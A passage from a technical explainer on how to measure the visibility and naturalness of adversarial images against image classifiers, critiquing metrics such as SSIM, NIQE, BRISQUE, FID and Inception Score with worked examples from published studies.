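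Averaging over a whole image also dilutes damage in one spot. *Hide and Seek* (Liu and colleagues) scored a backdoor attack that stamps a 4-by-4-pixel black-and-white square into the corner of an image. Its mean SSIM was 0.953, almost the same as the 0.957 of PGD, which spreads faint noise across the whole image. Participants who compared images side by side noticed patch attacks of this type 92.7% of the time on average, against 62.0% for the noise-based evasion attacks. A map of each window's SSIM score, or just the lowest score, would reveal such a patch.

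SSIM can miss changes in colour because many programs convert both images to grey before computing it, usually as 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue. Suppose a grey patch with all three channels at 100 turns a dusky pink, with red at 159, green at 70 and blue still at 100. Its grey level is still 100 after rounding, so the grey-level SSIM is 1, the maximum, although the PSNR over the three colour channels is only 16.5 dB. An attack that recolours an image at constant grey level could therefore get an excellent SSIM for a change that anyone would see.

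Most recolouring attacks don't preserve the grey level, and they score badly on every metric. The hue-and-saturation attack of Hosseini and Poovendran keeps the largest of a pixel's three colour values fixed, but the grey level can still change. For example, pure red and pure blue both have a largest value of 255, but their grey levels are 76 and 29. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, this attack averaged 16.51 dB PSNR, 0.646 SSIM and 0.066 LPIPS, and the Instagram filter averaged 12.57 dB, 0.722 and 0.083. PGD scored 32.75 dB, 0.957 and 0.005. These scores correctly reflect that both recolourings are visible, but they can't be used to distinguish a natural recolouring from an absurd one.

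Small shifts and rotations of the whole image also score badly, because these measures compare pixels at the same position. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, measured two CIFAR-10 images after a slight rotation and shift. At least 3,010 of the 3,072 values in each image had changed, some by 87% of the full range or more. SSIM did no better, scoring 0.36 for a picture of a horse that still looked plainly the same.

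### Small norms and what people see

Handwritten digits give some reason to doubt the usual assumption that images within a norm limit look alike. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, searched a digit collection for the closest images from different classes. A 3 and a 7 differed in 63 pixels, and a 7 and a 9 were 3.21 apart in L2, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Changing every pixel of a digit by 0.2 gives a larger L2 distance, 5.6, yet the digit stays easy to read. He preferred L∞ for this reason, but noted that L0 and L1 (the sum of the absolute changes) can do better in other cases.

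Sharif and colleagues recruited 399 participants online for three studies, one for each norm, and asked them to name the digit or object in 25 small images. One group saw unaltered images. Another saw adversarial images from attacks that were not designed to mislead people. A third saw images at a similar distance from the originals, but made to mislead people as well as the classifier.

| Study | Distance from original | Correct labels, unaltered | Correct, ordinary attack | Correct, made to mislead people |
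|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, handwritten digits | 4–5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

For the digits, a member of the team redrew 75 images by hand in a photo editor, changing an average of 4.48% of the pixels (about 35 out of 784), which is enough to add or remove a stroke. For the CIFAR-10 photographs, an algorithm raised SSIM for one group and lowered it for the other while keeping the norm within its limit. At the same L2 distance, people recognised the high-SSIM images far better than the low-SSIM ones, so the L2 study is also evidence for SSIM.

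The digit result is convincing, but the photograph results depend on rather loose limits. An L∞ of 0.1 is 25.5 levels, about three times the common limit of 8. An L2 of 6 on images this small gives a PSNR of 19.3 dB, or a typical change of almost 28 levels. The researchers found no accepted L2 limit and picked 6 because people could still recognize the ordinary attack's images at that distance. They acknowledge that lower limits might make it impossible to mislead people. They also say their results show only that the limits in earlier papers would have allowed visible adversarial images, not that the images in those papers were visible.

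The task matters too. Participants only named what they saw, so a correct label is evidence of preserved content but not of invisibility.

Some later work has responded by keeping the norm and making it much smaller. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *AFLOW*, report success rates of up to 96.73% on ImageNet photographs while changing each colour value by at most one level. Li, He and colleagues (2025), in *AdvAD*, average 99.9% success on much larger images with an L2 of 1.34 and a PSNR of 49.74 dB, which is about a thousandth of the mean squared error in the L2 study above. The argument that a small norm permits visible changes is much weaker at that size. In the bird experiment by Redgrave and Czajka, for instance, people did poorly at spotting changes of 1 or 2 levels. A tiny norm is therefore decent evidence that a change is invisible, although a large norm is only weak evidence that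 it is visible.

Other researchers replaced the norm. Zhang and colleagues asked people which of two distorted patches was closer to the original. L2 agreed with their choices 63.2% of the time and SSIM 63.1%. Distances based on three trained classifiers agreed 67.0% to 68.9% of the time, even before learned weights were added. People's own consistency was 73.9%. According to Ghildyal and Liu, Laidlaw and colleagues (2020) then used LPIPS instead of a norm to limit an attack, and found that it matched human opinion well on adversarial images.

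In *Demiguise Attack*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2021) built three versions of the CW attack that differ only in the similarity score they try to preserve. All three fooled the classifier every time. The PSNR version left visible noise across the image. The SSIM version was less noticeable but put a lot of noise along the four borders, probably because edge pixels fall into fewer of the windows that SSIM averages over and so count for less. The LPIPS version made much larger pixel changes, but these resembled shifts in lighting and looked the cleanest to the researchers. These visual comparisons use selected pictures, so they are weaker evidence than a test with a panel of viewers. Still, the border noise is a useful warning that an attack that optimises a score will tend to put its changes wherever that score is least sensitive.

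SSIM can also be high for images of different things. Sharif and colleagues found an SSIM of 0.89 between pictures of two different animals and 0.95 between a portrait and a copy with another actor's face swapped in. Adding uniform noise to the same originals, which left the animal and the person unchanged, gave lower scores of 0.77 and 0.87. Sharif and colleagues advise researchers to use studies with people alongside any of these metrics.

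### Why numbers from two papers may not match

The most basic mismatch is the pixel scale. The noisy grey patch has an L2 of 80 if pixels run from 0 to 255, and 0.31 if they run from 0 to 1. Papers don't always state the scale, but readers can often work it out from a second score. Li and colleagues report an L2 of 1.34 on 224-by-224 colour images. That implies a PSNR of 49.2 dB on a scale of 0 to 1, close to the 49.74 dB they list, but 97 dB on a scale of 0 to 255. Image size also matters, because the same L2 of 1.34 on a 32-by-32 CIFAR-10 image would mean a PSNR of 32.3 dB, a far more visible change.

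Using the wrong pixel scale can make an SSIM score meaningless with no sign of an error. If the pixels run from 0 to 1 but the program uses the constants for 0 to 255, the constants outweigh the other terms and the noisy patch scores 1.000 instead of 0.48. A similar mistake is possible with LPIPS, because its released code expects values from −1 to 1.

Papers also count and normalise norms differently. A pixel that changes in all three colour channels may add one or three to L0. Liu and colleagues divide every norm by the size of the image. This turns L1 into an average change but makes little sense for L∞, which is the largest change. A largest change of 8 becomes 8 / 3,072 ≈ 0.003 on a 32-by-32 colour image and 0.00005 on a 224-by-224 one. Their L∞ figures can rank attacks on the same images but are not comparable with L∞ values from other papers.

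Resizing changes the scores because it averages neighbouring pixels. If an evaluator shrinks the noisy patch to half its width and height, and the noise at neighbouring pixels is unrelated, the noise variance falls from 64 to 16. PSNR rises from 30.1 to 36.1 dB and SSIM from 0.48 to 0.79, though the attack is the same. The scores for the evenly brighter patch do not improve. Li and colleagues shrink their 299-by-299 originals to 224 by 224 before attacking them. This is common practice, and the fair comparison is then with the shrunken original. But a claim about the full-size photograph needs scores from full-size images.

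Rounding affects both similarity scores and success rates, so both should be measured on the saved file. Li and colleagues feed unrounded values directly into the classifier for AdvAD-X, an extreme version of their attack, and acknowledge that this setting is idealised. If every change is smaller than half a level, the unrounded image has a PSNR above 54 dB, but saving the file rounds every pixel back to its original value and removes the attack.

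LPIPS scores depend on the feature extractor, or backbone. The original paper offers AlexNet, VGG and SqueezeNet, each with its own layers and weights, so a score of 0.05 with one backbone doesn't represent the same amount of difference as 0.05 with another. Wang and colleagues used VGG, and Laidlaw and colleagues used AlexNet. Readers need to know both the backbone and the version of the weights to interpret a reported LPIPS score.

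An average PSNR over many images is ambiguous because it can be computed in two ways. One is to average the PSNRs of the individual images, and the other is to average their MSEs and convert the result to PSNR. The two agree only if every image has the same MSE. Suppose one image has an MSE of 1 and another 99. Their PSNRs are 48.1 and 28.2 dB, which average to 38.2 dB, but their mean MSE is 50, which converts to 31.1 dB. Because PSNR uses a logarithm, averaging the PSNRs can never give the lower figure.

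The results of Liu and colleagues include both mean MSE and mean PSNR, so readers can see the size of the gap:

| Attack | Mean MSE | PSNR computed from mean MSE | Reported mean PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 59.20 | 30.4 dB | 30.42 dB |
| PGD | 35.07 | 32.7 dB | 32.75 dB |
| CW | 3.686 | 42.5 dB | 44.32 dB |
| DeepFool | 24.55 | 34.2 dB | 40.98 dB |
| SmoothFool | 65.26 | 30.0 dB | 34.40 dB |

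FGSM (the fast gradient sign method) and PGD change pixels up to a fixed limit on nearly every image, so their distortion hardly varies and the mean PSNR agrees with the PSNR computed from the mean MSE. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that moves an image into another class. That change is tiny for some images and large for others, so the two PSNR values differ by almost 7 dB. DeepFool's mean PSNR of 40.98 dB corresponds to an MSE of about 5, which is typical of its images, but a few heavily distorted images raise the mean MSE to 24.55.

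The choice of average can reverse a ranking. SmoothFool, which smooths its perturbations, beats FGSM by 4 dB on mean PSNR but has the larger mean MSE. Both averages are valid, but a paper should report which one it used and preferably add the median and the worst few per cent. It should also explain how it handled images that the attack left unchanged, because their PSNR is infinite and just one of them makes the mean infinite unless the program caps or drops it.

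### Attacks that rebuild the image

Some attacks lower the similarity before they add any perturbation, because they pass the image through an autoencoder. Its encoder network compresses the image into a shorter code, and its decoder network rebuilds the image from that code. The attacker can then alter the code instead of the pixels, as attacks through a latent diffusion model do. But the decoder never reproduces the image exactly, even if the attacker changes nothing. Fine texture, small lettering and distant faces tend to degrade most.

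The evaluator therefore needs a third image, the plain reconstruction, which has gone through the encoder and decoder without an attack. Suppose the plain reconstruction has an MSE of 60 against the original (a PSNR of 30.3 dB), and the adversarial image has an MSE of 15 against the plain reconstruction (36.4 dB). If the two errors are uncorrelated, their MSEs add, so the adversarial image has an MSE of 75 against the original (29.4 dB).

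The invisibility claim depends on the 29.4 dB between the adversarial image and the original, because a viewer who has the original will compare those two. A paper that reported only the 36.4 dB, measured against the reconstruction, would hide most of the damage. In this example, the plain reconstruction's score against the original shows that most of the damage comes from the autoencoder. Removing the perturbation would gain only about 1 dB, so a better autoencoder would help the attacker more than a gentler attack. This baseline also matters when two papers use different autoencoders, since the attack with the worse score may have the smaller perturbation. All other full-reference metrics need the baseline too, and the gap between reconstruction and attack may be quite different in LPIPS than in PSNR.

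The victim model should also classify the plain reconstructions, so that errors the autoencoder causes don't count as successes for the perturbation.

Some attacks that work through a generative model avoid this problem. AFLOW uses a normalizing flow, a network built entirely from reversible steps, so an unaltered code decodes to the original image. AdvAD follows the step-by-step procedure of diffusion models without a denoising network. It adds known noise to the original and then removes that same noise, so it also recovers the original if the attack adds nothing. An evaluator can check this in a few minutes by running either method with the perturbation switched off. The output should match the original file, apart from rounding.

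## Scoring an adversarial image without its original

A content moderator who reviews an uploaded picture usually has no original to compare it with. For some attacks, no original exists, because the attacker generated the picture from a class label such as "tench". Full-reference metrics don't work in either case, but a no-reference metric needs only the picture.

Quality researchers also needed to score images without the originals. *Perceptual Quality Prediction on Authentically Distorted Images Using a Bag of Features* (Ghadiyaram and Bovik, 2016) gives the example of wireless services that want to monitor picture quality but don't have the reference images. Unrestricted attacks also need this kind of score. *Content-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a diffusion-based attack called ACA, defines the aim of such attacks as maximising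 the classifier's loss on condition that the image "is natural". The definition sets no limit on the distance from the original, although ACA's own loss function includes a small penalty for it. NIQE and BRISQUE are common measures of naturalness.

### BRISQUE and NIQE

Both metrics rely on the fact that pixel brightnesses in an undistorted photograph, measured relative to their surroundings, form something close to a bell curve. Blur, noise and compression change the shape of that curve in characteristic ways. *No-Reference Image Quality Assessment in the Spatial Domain* (Mittal, Moorthy and Bovik, 2012) introduced BRISQUE, which works in four steps.

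1. Normalise every pixel. Take the brightness I at each position, subtract the mean μ of a 7-by-7 window around it, and divide by the window's standard deviation σ plus 1. The window gives more weight to its centre, and the 1 prevents division by zero in flat areas.

$$\hat{I}(i,j) = \frac{I(i,j) - \mu(i,j)}{\sigma(i,j) + 1}$$

2. Fit a curve to the histogram of these values. The curve has a variance and a shape parameter α, which is 2 for a bell curve and 1 for a sharper peak with heavier tails.

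$$f(x) = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta\,\Gamma(1/\alpha)} \exp\left(-\left(\frac{|x|}{\beta}\right)^{\alpha}\right)$$

Here β sets the width and follows from α and the variance, and Γ is the gamma function.

3. Multiply each normalised value by its neighbour's, in four directions (horizontal, vertical and the two diagonals). Fit a lopsided version of the curve to each set of products and keep four numbers per direction: shape, mean, left variance and right variance. With the two numbers from step 2, that makes 18. Shrink the image to half size and repeat, for a total of 36.

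4. Feed the 36 numbers to a regressor, a program that has learned to predict a quality rating from them. Mittal and colleagues used the LIVE database, with 779 distorted versions of 29 photographs and people's ratings of them. A lower BRISQUE score means better predicted quality.

Raising every pixel of the previous section's grey patch by 8 levels also raises the local mean by 8, so every normalised value stays at zero and the score doesn't change. Random noise of ±8 gives a standard deviation of about 8, so the normalised values become roughly +0.89 and −0.89, which looks nothing like a bell curve. The calculation uses only brightness, so the patch that turned dusky pink at a constant grey level would also keep its score. Each histogram pools the whole image, so the position of a change hardly matters, and a small sticker in one corner contributes very few of the values.

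NIQE uses the same kind of features but needs no ratings. Its developers cut 125 good photographs into patches, usually 96 by 96 pixels, kept the sharp ones, and computed 36 features for each patch. The mean $\nu_n$ and covariance $\Sigma_n$ of those features serve as a model of natural photographs. To score a new image, NIQE computes the same two quantities from its patches, $\nu_x$ and $\Sigma_x$, and measures the distance between the two:

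$$\mathrm{NIQE} = \sqrt{(\nu_n - \nu_x)^{T}\left(\frac{\Sigma_n + \Sigma_x}{2}\right)^{-1}(\nu_n - \nu_x)}$$

A lower score is again better. An image of 224 by 224 pixels holds only four full patches, and the original program crops away the rest, about a quarter of the image. The NIQE score of a single image this size is therefore quite noisy.

BRISQUE did well on the distortions it was trained on. In tests on photographs left out of the training, its rank correlation with people's ratings was 0.94, against 0.91 for SSIM and 0.86 for PSNR, which both use the original. But the LIVE database, used for these tests, contains only two kinds of compression, white noise, blur and simulated transmission errors. Mittal and colleagues also used a second database with 17 kinds of distortion, but tested only the four that BRISQUE had been trained on. Zhang, Zhang and Bovik (2015) warn in *A Feature-Enriched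 Completely Blind Image Quality Evaluator* that metrics trained on ratings often generalise weakly. These tests don't show how BRISQUE handles a photograph that a diffusion model has partly redrawn.

### NIMA, MUSIQ and CLIP-IQA

Later metrics replace the 36 hand-designed features with a trained network. Higher scores are better for the three metrics below, whereas lower scores are better for BRISQUE and NIQE.

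NIMA adapts an image classifier to predict how a group of people would spread their votes over the scores from 1 to 10. The quality score is the mean of that predicted distribution. One version, trained on votes for about 250,000 pictures from a photography contest site, predicts aesthetic appeal. Another, trained on ratings of artificially distorted images, predicts technical quality. If a paper reports "NIMA" without naming the version, readers can't tell which of these was measured. The difference matters for attacks that change colour, because the aesthetic version might give a dramatic orange sky a high score whether or not it was in the original.

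MUSIQ predicts the average rating directly. It uses patches from the full-size image and from smaller copies, so the evaluator doesn't have to resize or crop the image to a fixed square, which could remove the fine noise an attack added. It also comes in several versions, some trained on ratings of technical quality and one on the contest votes.

CLIP-IQA needs no quality ratings in its basic form. It uses CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with their captions, and compares the image with two phrases, "Good photo." and "Bad photo." If the similarities are $s_1$ and $s_2$, after CLIP's usual scaling, the score is

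$$\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2}}$$

This score depends on how people use those words in web captions, so it probably measures the choice of subject as well as sharpness and lighting.

### One paper's scores in full

In *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report one of the more complete sets of quality scores for unrestricted attacks. Their method converts a photograph into the latent code of a diffusion model, partly adds noise, and removes the noise in five steps. Before the first step and after each one, it queries the victim model up to 60 or 120 times and adjusts the code to make an error more likely. They built six versions of the method, each around an existing query-based attack (NES, ZOsignSGD, SignHunter, Bandits, Square or SimBA), and ran them on 1,000 ImageNet photographs against eleven victim models.

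Four of the comparison attacks (DiffAttack, ACA, APA-SG and APA-GC) compute their changes on a surrogate. NatADiff also uses a surrogate but generates its images from scratch. Latent-HSJA queries the victim but uses only the predicted label. In the table, MS-SSIM is SSIM at several image sizes, FSIM compares local structures, and TOPIQ-FR compares network activations. Lower is better for LPIPS, DISTS, NIQE and BRISQUE, and higher is better for the rest.

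| Images | NIQE | BRISQUE | LPIPS | DISTS | PSNR | SSIM | MS-SSIM | FSIM | TOPIQ-FR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 5.64 | 17.58 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| DiffAttack | 5.83 | 18.00 | 0.143 | 0.155 | 22.51 | 0.664 | 0.888 | 0.835 | 0.613 |
| ACA | 7.52 | 26.47 | 0.386 | 0.259 | 17.96 | 0.565 | 0.727 | 0.726 | 0.352 |
| APA-SG | 6.16 | 26.90 | 0.250 | 0.197 | 19.48 | 0.650 | 0.805 | 0.785 | 0.433 |
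| APA-GC | 5.50 | 24.40 | 0.220 | 0.203 | 21.09 | 0.667 | 0.853 | 0.813 | 0.481 |
| NatADiff | 6.74 | 18.06 | 0.738 | 0.410 | 9.06 | 0.179 | 0.120 | 0.519 | 0.240 |
| Latent-HSJA, 360 queries | 8.07 | 22.68 | 0.212 | 0.197 | 21.16 | 0.610 | 0.833 | 0.801 | 0.547 |
| Latent-HSJA, 720 queries | 7.13 | 20.53 | 0.184 | 0.177 | 21.76 | 0.627 | 0.853 | 0.814 | 0.576 |
| Latent-NES | 5.19 | 16.98 | 0.109 | 0.119 | 23.20 | 0.682 | 0.902 | 0.850 | 0.717 |
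| Latent-ZOsignSGD | 5.19 | 16.95 | 0.108 | 0.118 | 23.25 | 0.684 | 0.903 | 0.850 | 0.720 |
| Latent-SignHunter | 5.58 | 14.92 | 0.151 | 0.146 | 22.24 | 0.678 | 0.892 | 0.845 | 0.604 |
| Latent-Bandits | 4.90 | 17.61 | 0.142 | 0.148 | 22.28 | 0.651 | 0.876 | 0.832 | 0.635 |
| Latent-Square | 5.54 | 16.68 | 0.109 | 0.109 | 22.85 | 0.693 | 0.898 | 0.857 | 0.719 |
| Latent-SimBA | 5.69 | 17.09 | 0.077 | 0.085 | 24.48 | 0.721 | 0.929 | 0.872 | 0.806 |

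The last six rows show the new attacks in their simplest form, with 60 queries per step. Chen and colleagues also tried two kinds of guidance. Adaptive-target guidance (ATG) steers the diffusion model towards the class that the victim ranks just behind the correct one, at a strength of 1.5 or 2.5. Target-search guidance (TSG) searches for a small change to the text prompt that helps the attack. The next table gives NIQE and BRISQUE, in that order, for all 42 settings.

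| Attack | 60 queries | 60, ATG 1.5 | 60, ATG 2.5 | 60, TSG | 120 queries | 120, ATG 1.5 | 120, ATG 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 5.19 / 16.98 | 5.17 / 17.25 | 5.16 / 17.88 | 5.28 / 16.97 | 5.19 / 16.96 | 5.17 / 17.26 | 5.16 / 17.81 |
| ZOsignSGD | 5.19 / 16.95 | 5.18 / 17.22 | 5.17 / 17.82 | 5.29 / 16.93 | 5.20 / 16.97 | 5.20 / 17.22 | 5.17 / 17.84 |
| SignHunter | 5.58 / 14.92 | 5.50 / 15.39 | 5.44 / 16.18 | 5.60 / 15.42 | 5.56 / 14.90 | 5.48 / 15.30 | 5.43 / 16.16 |
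| Bandits | 4.90 / 17.61 | 4.93 / 18.13 | 4.98 / 19.00 | 5.01 / 17.45 | 4.90 / 17.58 | 4.95 / 18.13 | 4.97 / 18.91 |
| Square | 5.54 / 16.68 | 5.47 / 16.86 | 5.39 / 17.36 | 5.59 / 16.82 | 5.51 / 16.74 | 5.44 / 16.83 | 5.36 / 17.35 |
| SimBA | 5.69 / 17.09 | 5.61 / 17.08 | 5.53 / 17.43 | 5.74 / 17.19 | 5.66 / 17.08 | 5.58 / 17.09 | 5.51 / 17.45 |

Among the other settings, ATG raised the full-reference score LPIPS the most, by 0.019 to 0.028 at the lower strength and by 0.043 to 0.060 at the higher one. TSG changed LPIPS by at most 0.012. Doubling the queries changed LPIPS by at most 0.003 and PSNR by at most 0.09 dB.

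The new attacks score from 4.90 to 5.74 on NIQE and from 14.90 to 19.00 on BRISQUE, close to the clean photographs. The surrogate-based attacks reach 7.52 on NIQE (ACA) and 26.90 on BRISQUE (APA-SG), and Latent-HSJA has the worst NIQE of all at 8.07. Chen and colleagues conclude that their attacks preserve both the content of the clean image and the statistics of natural images. The no-reference scores give some support to the claim about statistics, at least on average, but they can't support the claim about content because neither metric uses the original photograph.

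### Why an altered image can beat its original

In 29 of the 42 settings, the adversarial images score better on average than the clean photographs on both metrics. It is not obvious why an attack on a classifier would improve a photograph.

One reason is that the originals were already imperfect. Mittal and colleagues remark that all images are ostensibly distorted, and Ghadiyaram and Bovik point out that real photographs usually have a mixture of distortions. Blur makes the histogram more sharply peaked, which lowers the shape parameter α, while white noise trims the tails, which raises it. Suppose natural photographs have an α of 2.0 and a slightly blurry original has 1.6. An attack that adds fine grain could raise α to 1.9. This would shrink the gap from the natural value from 0.4 to 0.1, even though the image is still blurry and now has grain as well.

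NIQE may be especially prone to this because its model is built only from sharp patches, so it tends to penalise soft images and reward fine detail, whatever the source of the detail. The Latent-SimBA result suggests this happened here. SimBA changes the latent code one number at a time and is a weak attack. The victim models still classified 79.6% of its images correctly, compared with 89.4% of the clean ones. Its images are probably close to what the diffusion model would produce without an attack, and their NIQE of 5.69 is no better than that of the clean photographs. The attacks that change many numbers at once have lower (better) scores, so the improvement seems to come more from the perturbation than from the diffusion model's redrawing. Scores for images reconstructed without an attack would settle this, but the paper doesn't include them.

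A good score can also be wrong. In *Perceptual Attacks of No-Reference Image Quality Models with Human-in-the-Loop*, Zhang, Li and colleagues fooled all four no-reference metrics they tested.

A better NIQE or BRISQUE score doesn't mean that the image has changed less. NIQE measures how far each image lies from a model of natural photographs, and two images can be equally far from that model and still very different from each other. Among the six new attacks in their plainest form, Bandits has the best NIQE and SignHunter the best BRISQUE, but one of these two comes last on each of the seven full-reference metrics. SimBA comes first on all seven and has the worst NIQE of the six.

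Strengthening ATG guidance also moves the two kinds of score in opposite directions. SimBA's LPIPS rises from 0.077 to 0.105 and then 0.137, so the images become less similar to their originals, while NIQE improves from 5.69 to 5.61 and then 5.53.

APA-GC's results show most clearly why one metric is not enough. Its NIQE score of 5.50 is better than that of the clean photographs, yet Chen and colleagues show examples where it distorted a brick wall and left scribble-like patterns on a racetrack. Its BRISQUE score of 24.40 does indicate a problem. ACA inserted an extra aircraft into one scene, and neither metric would be expected to penalise it if it had been cleanly drawn.

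### When there is no original to compare with

NatADiff starts from random noise and a prompt that names both the true class and a wrong target class. There is no original photograph, so the full-reference columns compare its image with an unrelated picture of the same class. Chen and colleagues note this in a footnote to the row.

Comparing NatADiff's output with a picture the attack never used gives a PSNR of 9.06 dB, a typical difference of 90 levels. Two unrelated pictures would score about the same. If each has a standard deviation of 64 levels around the same mean, their difference has a variance of 2 × 64² = 8,192, which gives 9.0 dB. The low score therefore doesn't show that NatADiff damaged the image, and ranking it below ACA's 17.96 dB would be a mistake. LPIPS and DISTS have the same problem, because they also measure the distance to the unused picture. A results table should leave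 NatADiff's cells for all three metrics blank.

NIQE and BRISQUE can be used without the original image, but they can disagree. NatADiff's BRISQUE of 18.06 is close to the clean photographs' 17.58, but its NIQE of 6.74 is clearly worse than their 5.64. Part of that gap may come from the image generator, since diffusion images can differ statistically from photographs even without an attack. A fairer control is an image made by the same generator from the same random noise, with the attack switched off and a prompt that names only the true class. The difference between the two images' no-reference scores then shows what the attack added. People still have to judge whether the adversarial image shows the true class.

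### The paired-difference rule

A no-reference score means little alone. Programs for the same metric can differ in their colour conversion, resizing and trained parameters, so 17.58 in one paper may not correspond to 17.58 in another. Chen and colleagues don't name their code, but they do report clean scores, which lets readers judge the other rows against a baseline. An evaluator should go one step further and subtract image by image:

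$$d_i = s(x'_i) - s(x_i)$$

Here s is the metric, and $x_i$ and $x'_i$ are the i-th original and its adversarial image. For NIQE and BRISQUE, a positive difference means the score got worse. Both files need to have the same size and format and be scored with the same code. If the originals are JPEGs and the adversarial images are uncompressed, the difference will partly measure compression.

Pairing the scores shows the spread of the differences. It adds nothing to the mean, because the mean of the differences equals the difference between the two averages. Suppose an attack lowers NIQE by 2 on 500 blurry photographs and raises it by 2 on 500 sharp ones. The average is the same before and after the attack, although half the images got noticeably worse. Reporting the median, the worst few per cent and the share of images whose score got worse would help a reader see this.

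Pairing also makes small differences easier to confirm. If NIQE varies between images with a standard deviation of 1.5, the difference between the averages of two separate sets of 1,000 images has a standard error of about 0.067. If the two sets contain versions of the same 1,000 images and their scores correlate at 0.9, the standard error falls to 0.021. Latent-SimBA's average NIQE is 0.05 above the clean average, which is less than one standard error without pairing and more than two with it. The published table gives only averages, so readers can't tell whether the difference is real.

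If the attack rebuilds the image through an autoencoder or a diffusion model, the comparison should also include reconstructions made without the attack. As with similarity scores, the evaluator should state whether the averages include failed attacks.

The conclusion should stay close to what the metric measures. In the table, Latent-NES's adversarial images scored 0.45 better than their originals on NIQE and 0.60 better on BRISQUE, so by these metrics they lost no technical quality or naturalness on average. These scores don't justify calling the changes "imperceptible" or the images "unchanged". The images' PSNR is 23.20 dB, a typical change of almost 18 levels per colour value, and someone who had the original could well see the difference.

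## Deciding whether FID or Inception Score answers the question

Papers on adversarial images often report FID or Inception Score alongside SSIM and LPIPS, though they don't all measure the same thing. Researchers developed FID and Inception Score to judge image generators, which are networks that turn random numbers into pictures. A generated picture has no original, so researchers have to score a generator on a whole set of its pictures. Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs*, point out that both scores also work on other sets, such as altered photographs. But most adversarial images have originals, and neither score compares each image with its own original.

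### Inception Score

Salimans and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, proposed the Inception Score because generative adversarial networks (GANs), a popular type of generator, had no proper evaluation metric. The score relies on Inception-v3, a classifier that learned the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. For each image x, the classifier gives every class y a probability p(y|x). Averaging these predictions over the whole set gives p(y), and the score measures how much the individual predictions differ from that average:

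$$\mathrm{IS} = \exp\left(\mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(p(y|x)\,\|\,p(y)\right)\right]\right)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different two probability distributions are. The exponent equals the entropy of p(y) minus the average entropy of p(y|x). Entropy is high when probabilities are evenly spread and low when a prediction is confident, so the score is high when the classifier makes a confident prediction for each image and the set covers many classes. The score ranges from 1 to the number of classes.

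Suppose half the images in a set are cats and half are dogs, and Inception gives the right animal a probability of 90% and the other 10%. The average prediction is 50–50, with an entropy of 0.693. Each single prediction has an entropy of 0.325, so the Inception Score is exp(0.693 − 0.325) ≈ 1.44. If an attack makes Inception call every cat a dog and every dog a cat with 90% confidence, the score is still 1.44, because the formula doesn't use the original images or the correct labels.

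Inception Score also depends on the number of images. A set of N images cannot score above N, so 100 successful adversarial images can score at most 100, while ImageNet photographs scored 250.74 in tests by Alfarra and colleagues. *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* (Chong and Forsyth, 2019) proves that small sets always bias the score downwards, by an amount that depends on where the images come from. There is little reason to report Inception Score for adversarial images made from photographs.

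### FID and a single feature

Heusel and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which does use real images. The calculation has three steps:

1. Run both sets through Inception-v3 and keep 2,048 activations (features) per image from the layer just before the classification. Each is an average over an 8-by-8 grid of positions, so most information about location is lost.
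2. Compute the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the features in each set.
3. Combine them, with μ and Σ for the originals and μ′ and Σ′ for the adversarial images:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu - \mu'\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma + \Sigma' - 2(\Sigma\Sigma')^{1/2}\right)$$

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If the features of each set follow a normal distribution, FID is the smallest mean squared distance between paired features, over all ways of pairing the images in one set with those in the other. The pairing that gives the smallest distance need not match each original with its own adversarial image.

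With only one feature, the formula shrinks to (μ − μ′)² + (σ − σ′)², where σ is the standard deviation. Take originals whose feature x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and alter them in three ways:

| Change to each feature | Mean squared change per image | FID |
|---|---|---|
| x becomes −x | 4 | 0 |
| x becomes x + 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| x gets independent random noise with standard deviation 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.014 |

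In the first row, almost every image has changed, by 1.6 on average, but the bell curve is symmetric and the set as a whole looks the same, so the FID is 0. In the second row, the whole curve moves, and the FID reflects all of the change. In the third, the images change by as much as in the second, but in unrelated directions, so the curve only gets a little wider.

FID uses the pairing that minimizes the mean squared feature change, so it cannot exceed the mean under the real pairing, though it can be far below it. An evaluator who has the real pairs can calculate their mean squared feature change directly and see which images changed most.

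FID also assumes that features are normally distributed. A feature that is +1 half the time and −1 the other half has mean 0 and variance 1, so its FID from a standard normal distribution is 0.

### Too few images

Papers on image generators commonly compute FID from 50,000 images, while attack papers often have 1,000. FID uses a covariance matrix over 2,048 features, which needs at least 2,049 images to capture variation in every direction. With 1,000 images, the matrix has a rank of at most 999, so the images appear not to vary in at least 1,049 directions.

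Another 1,000 photographs from the same collection would miss different directions. Along a direction where one set varies with standard deviation σ and the other seems not to vary, the one-feature formula gives (σ − 0)², so FID counts the entire variance as a difference between the sets. For this reason alone, FID can be above zero for two samples of ordinary photographs.

Chong and Forsyth worked out how the error depends on the number of images N:

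$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{FID}_N] \approx \mathrm{FID}_\infty + \frac{K}{N}$$

FID squares differences, so sample means that are too high and too low both raise the score, and the error doesn't average out. The constant K depends on the generator and varied widely in the paper's experiments. Two separately trained networks with the same architecture even swapped ranks as N changed. Every attack therefore needs the same number of images, but that may not be enough for a fair ranking.

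Their remedy is to compute FID at several values of N, plot the results against 1/N, fit a straight line and read off its value at 1/N = 0. They did this with a pool of 50,000 images, which is easy to produce with a generator but rarely possible with an attack on 1,000 photographs.

### Which originals to compare with

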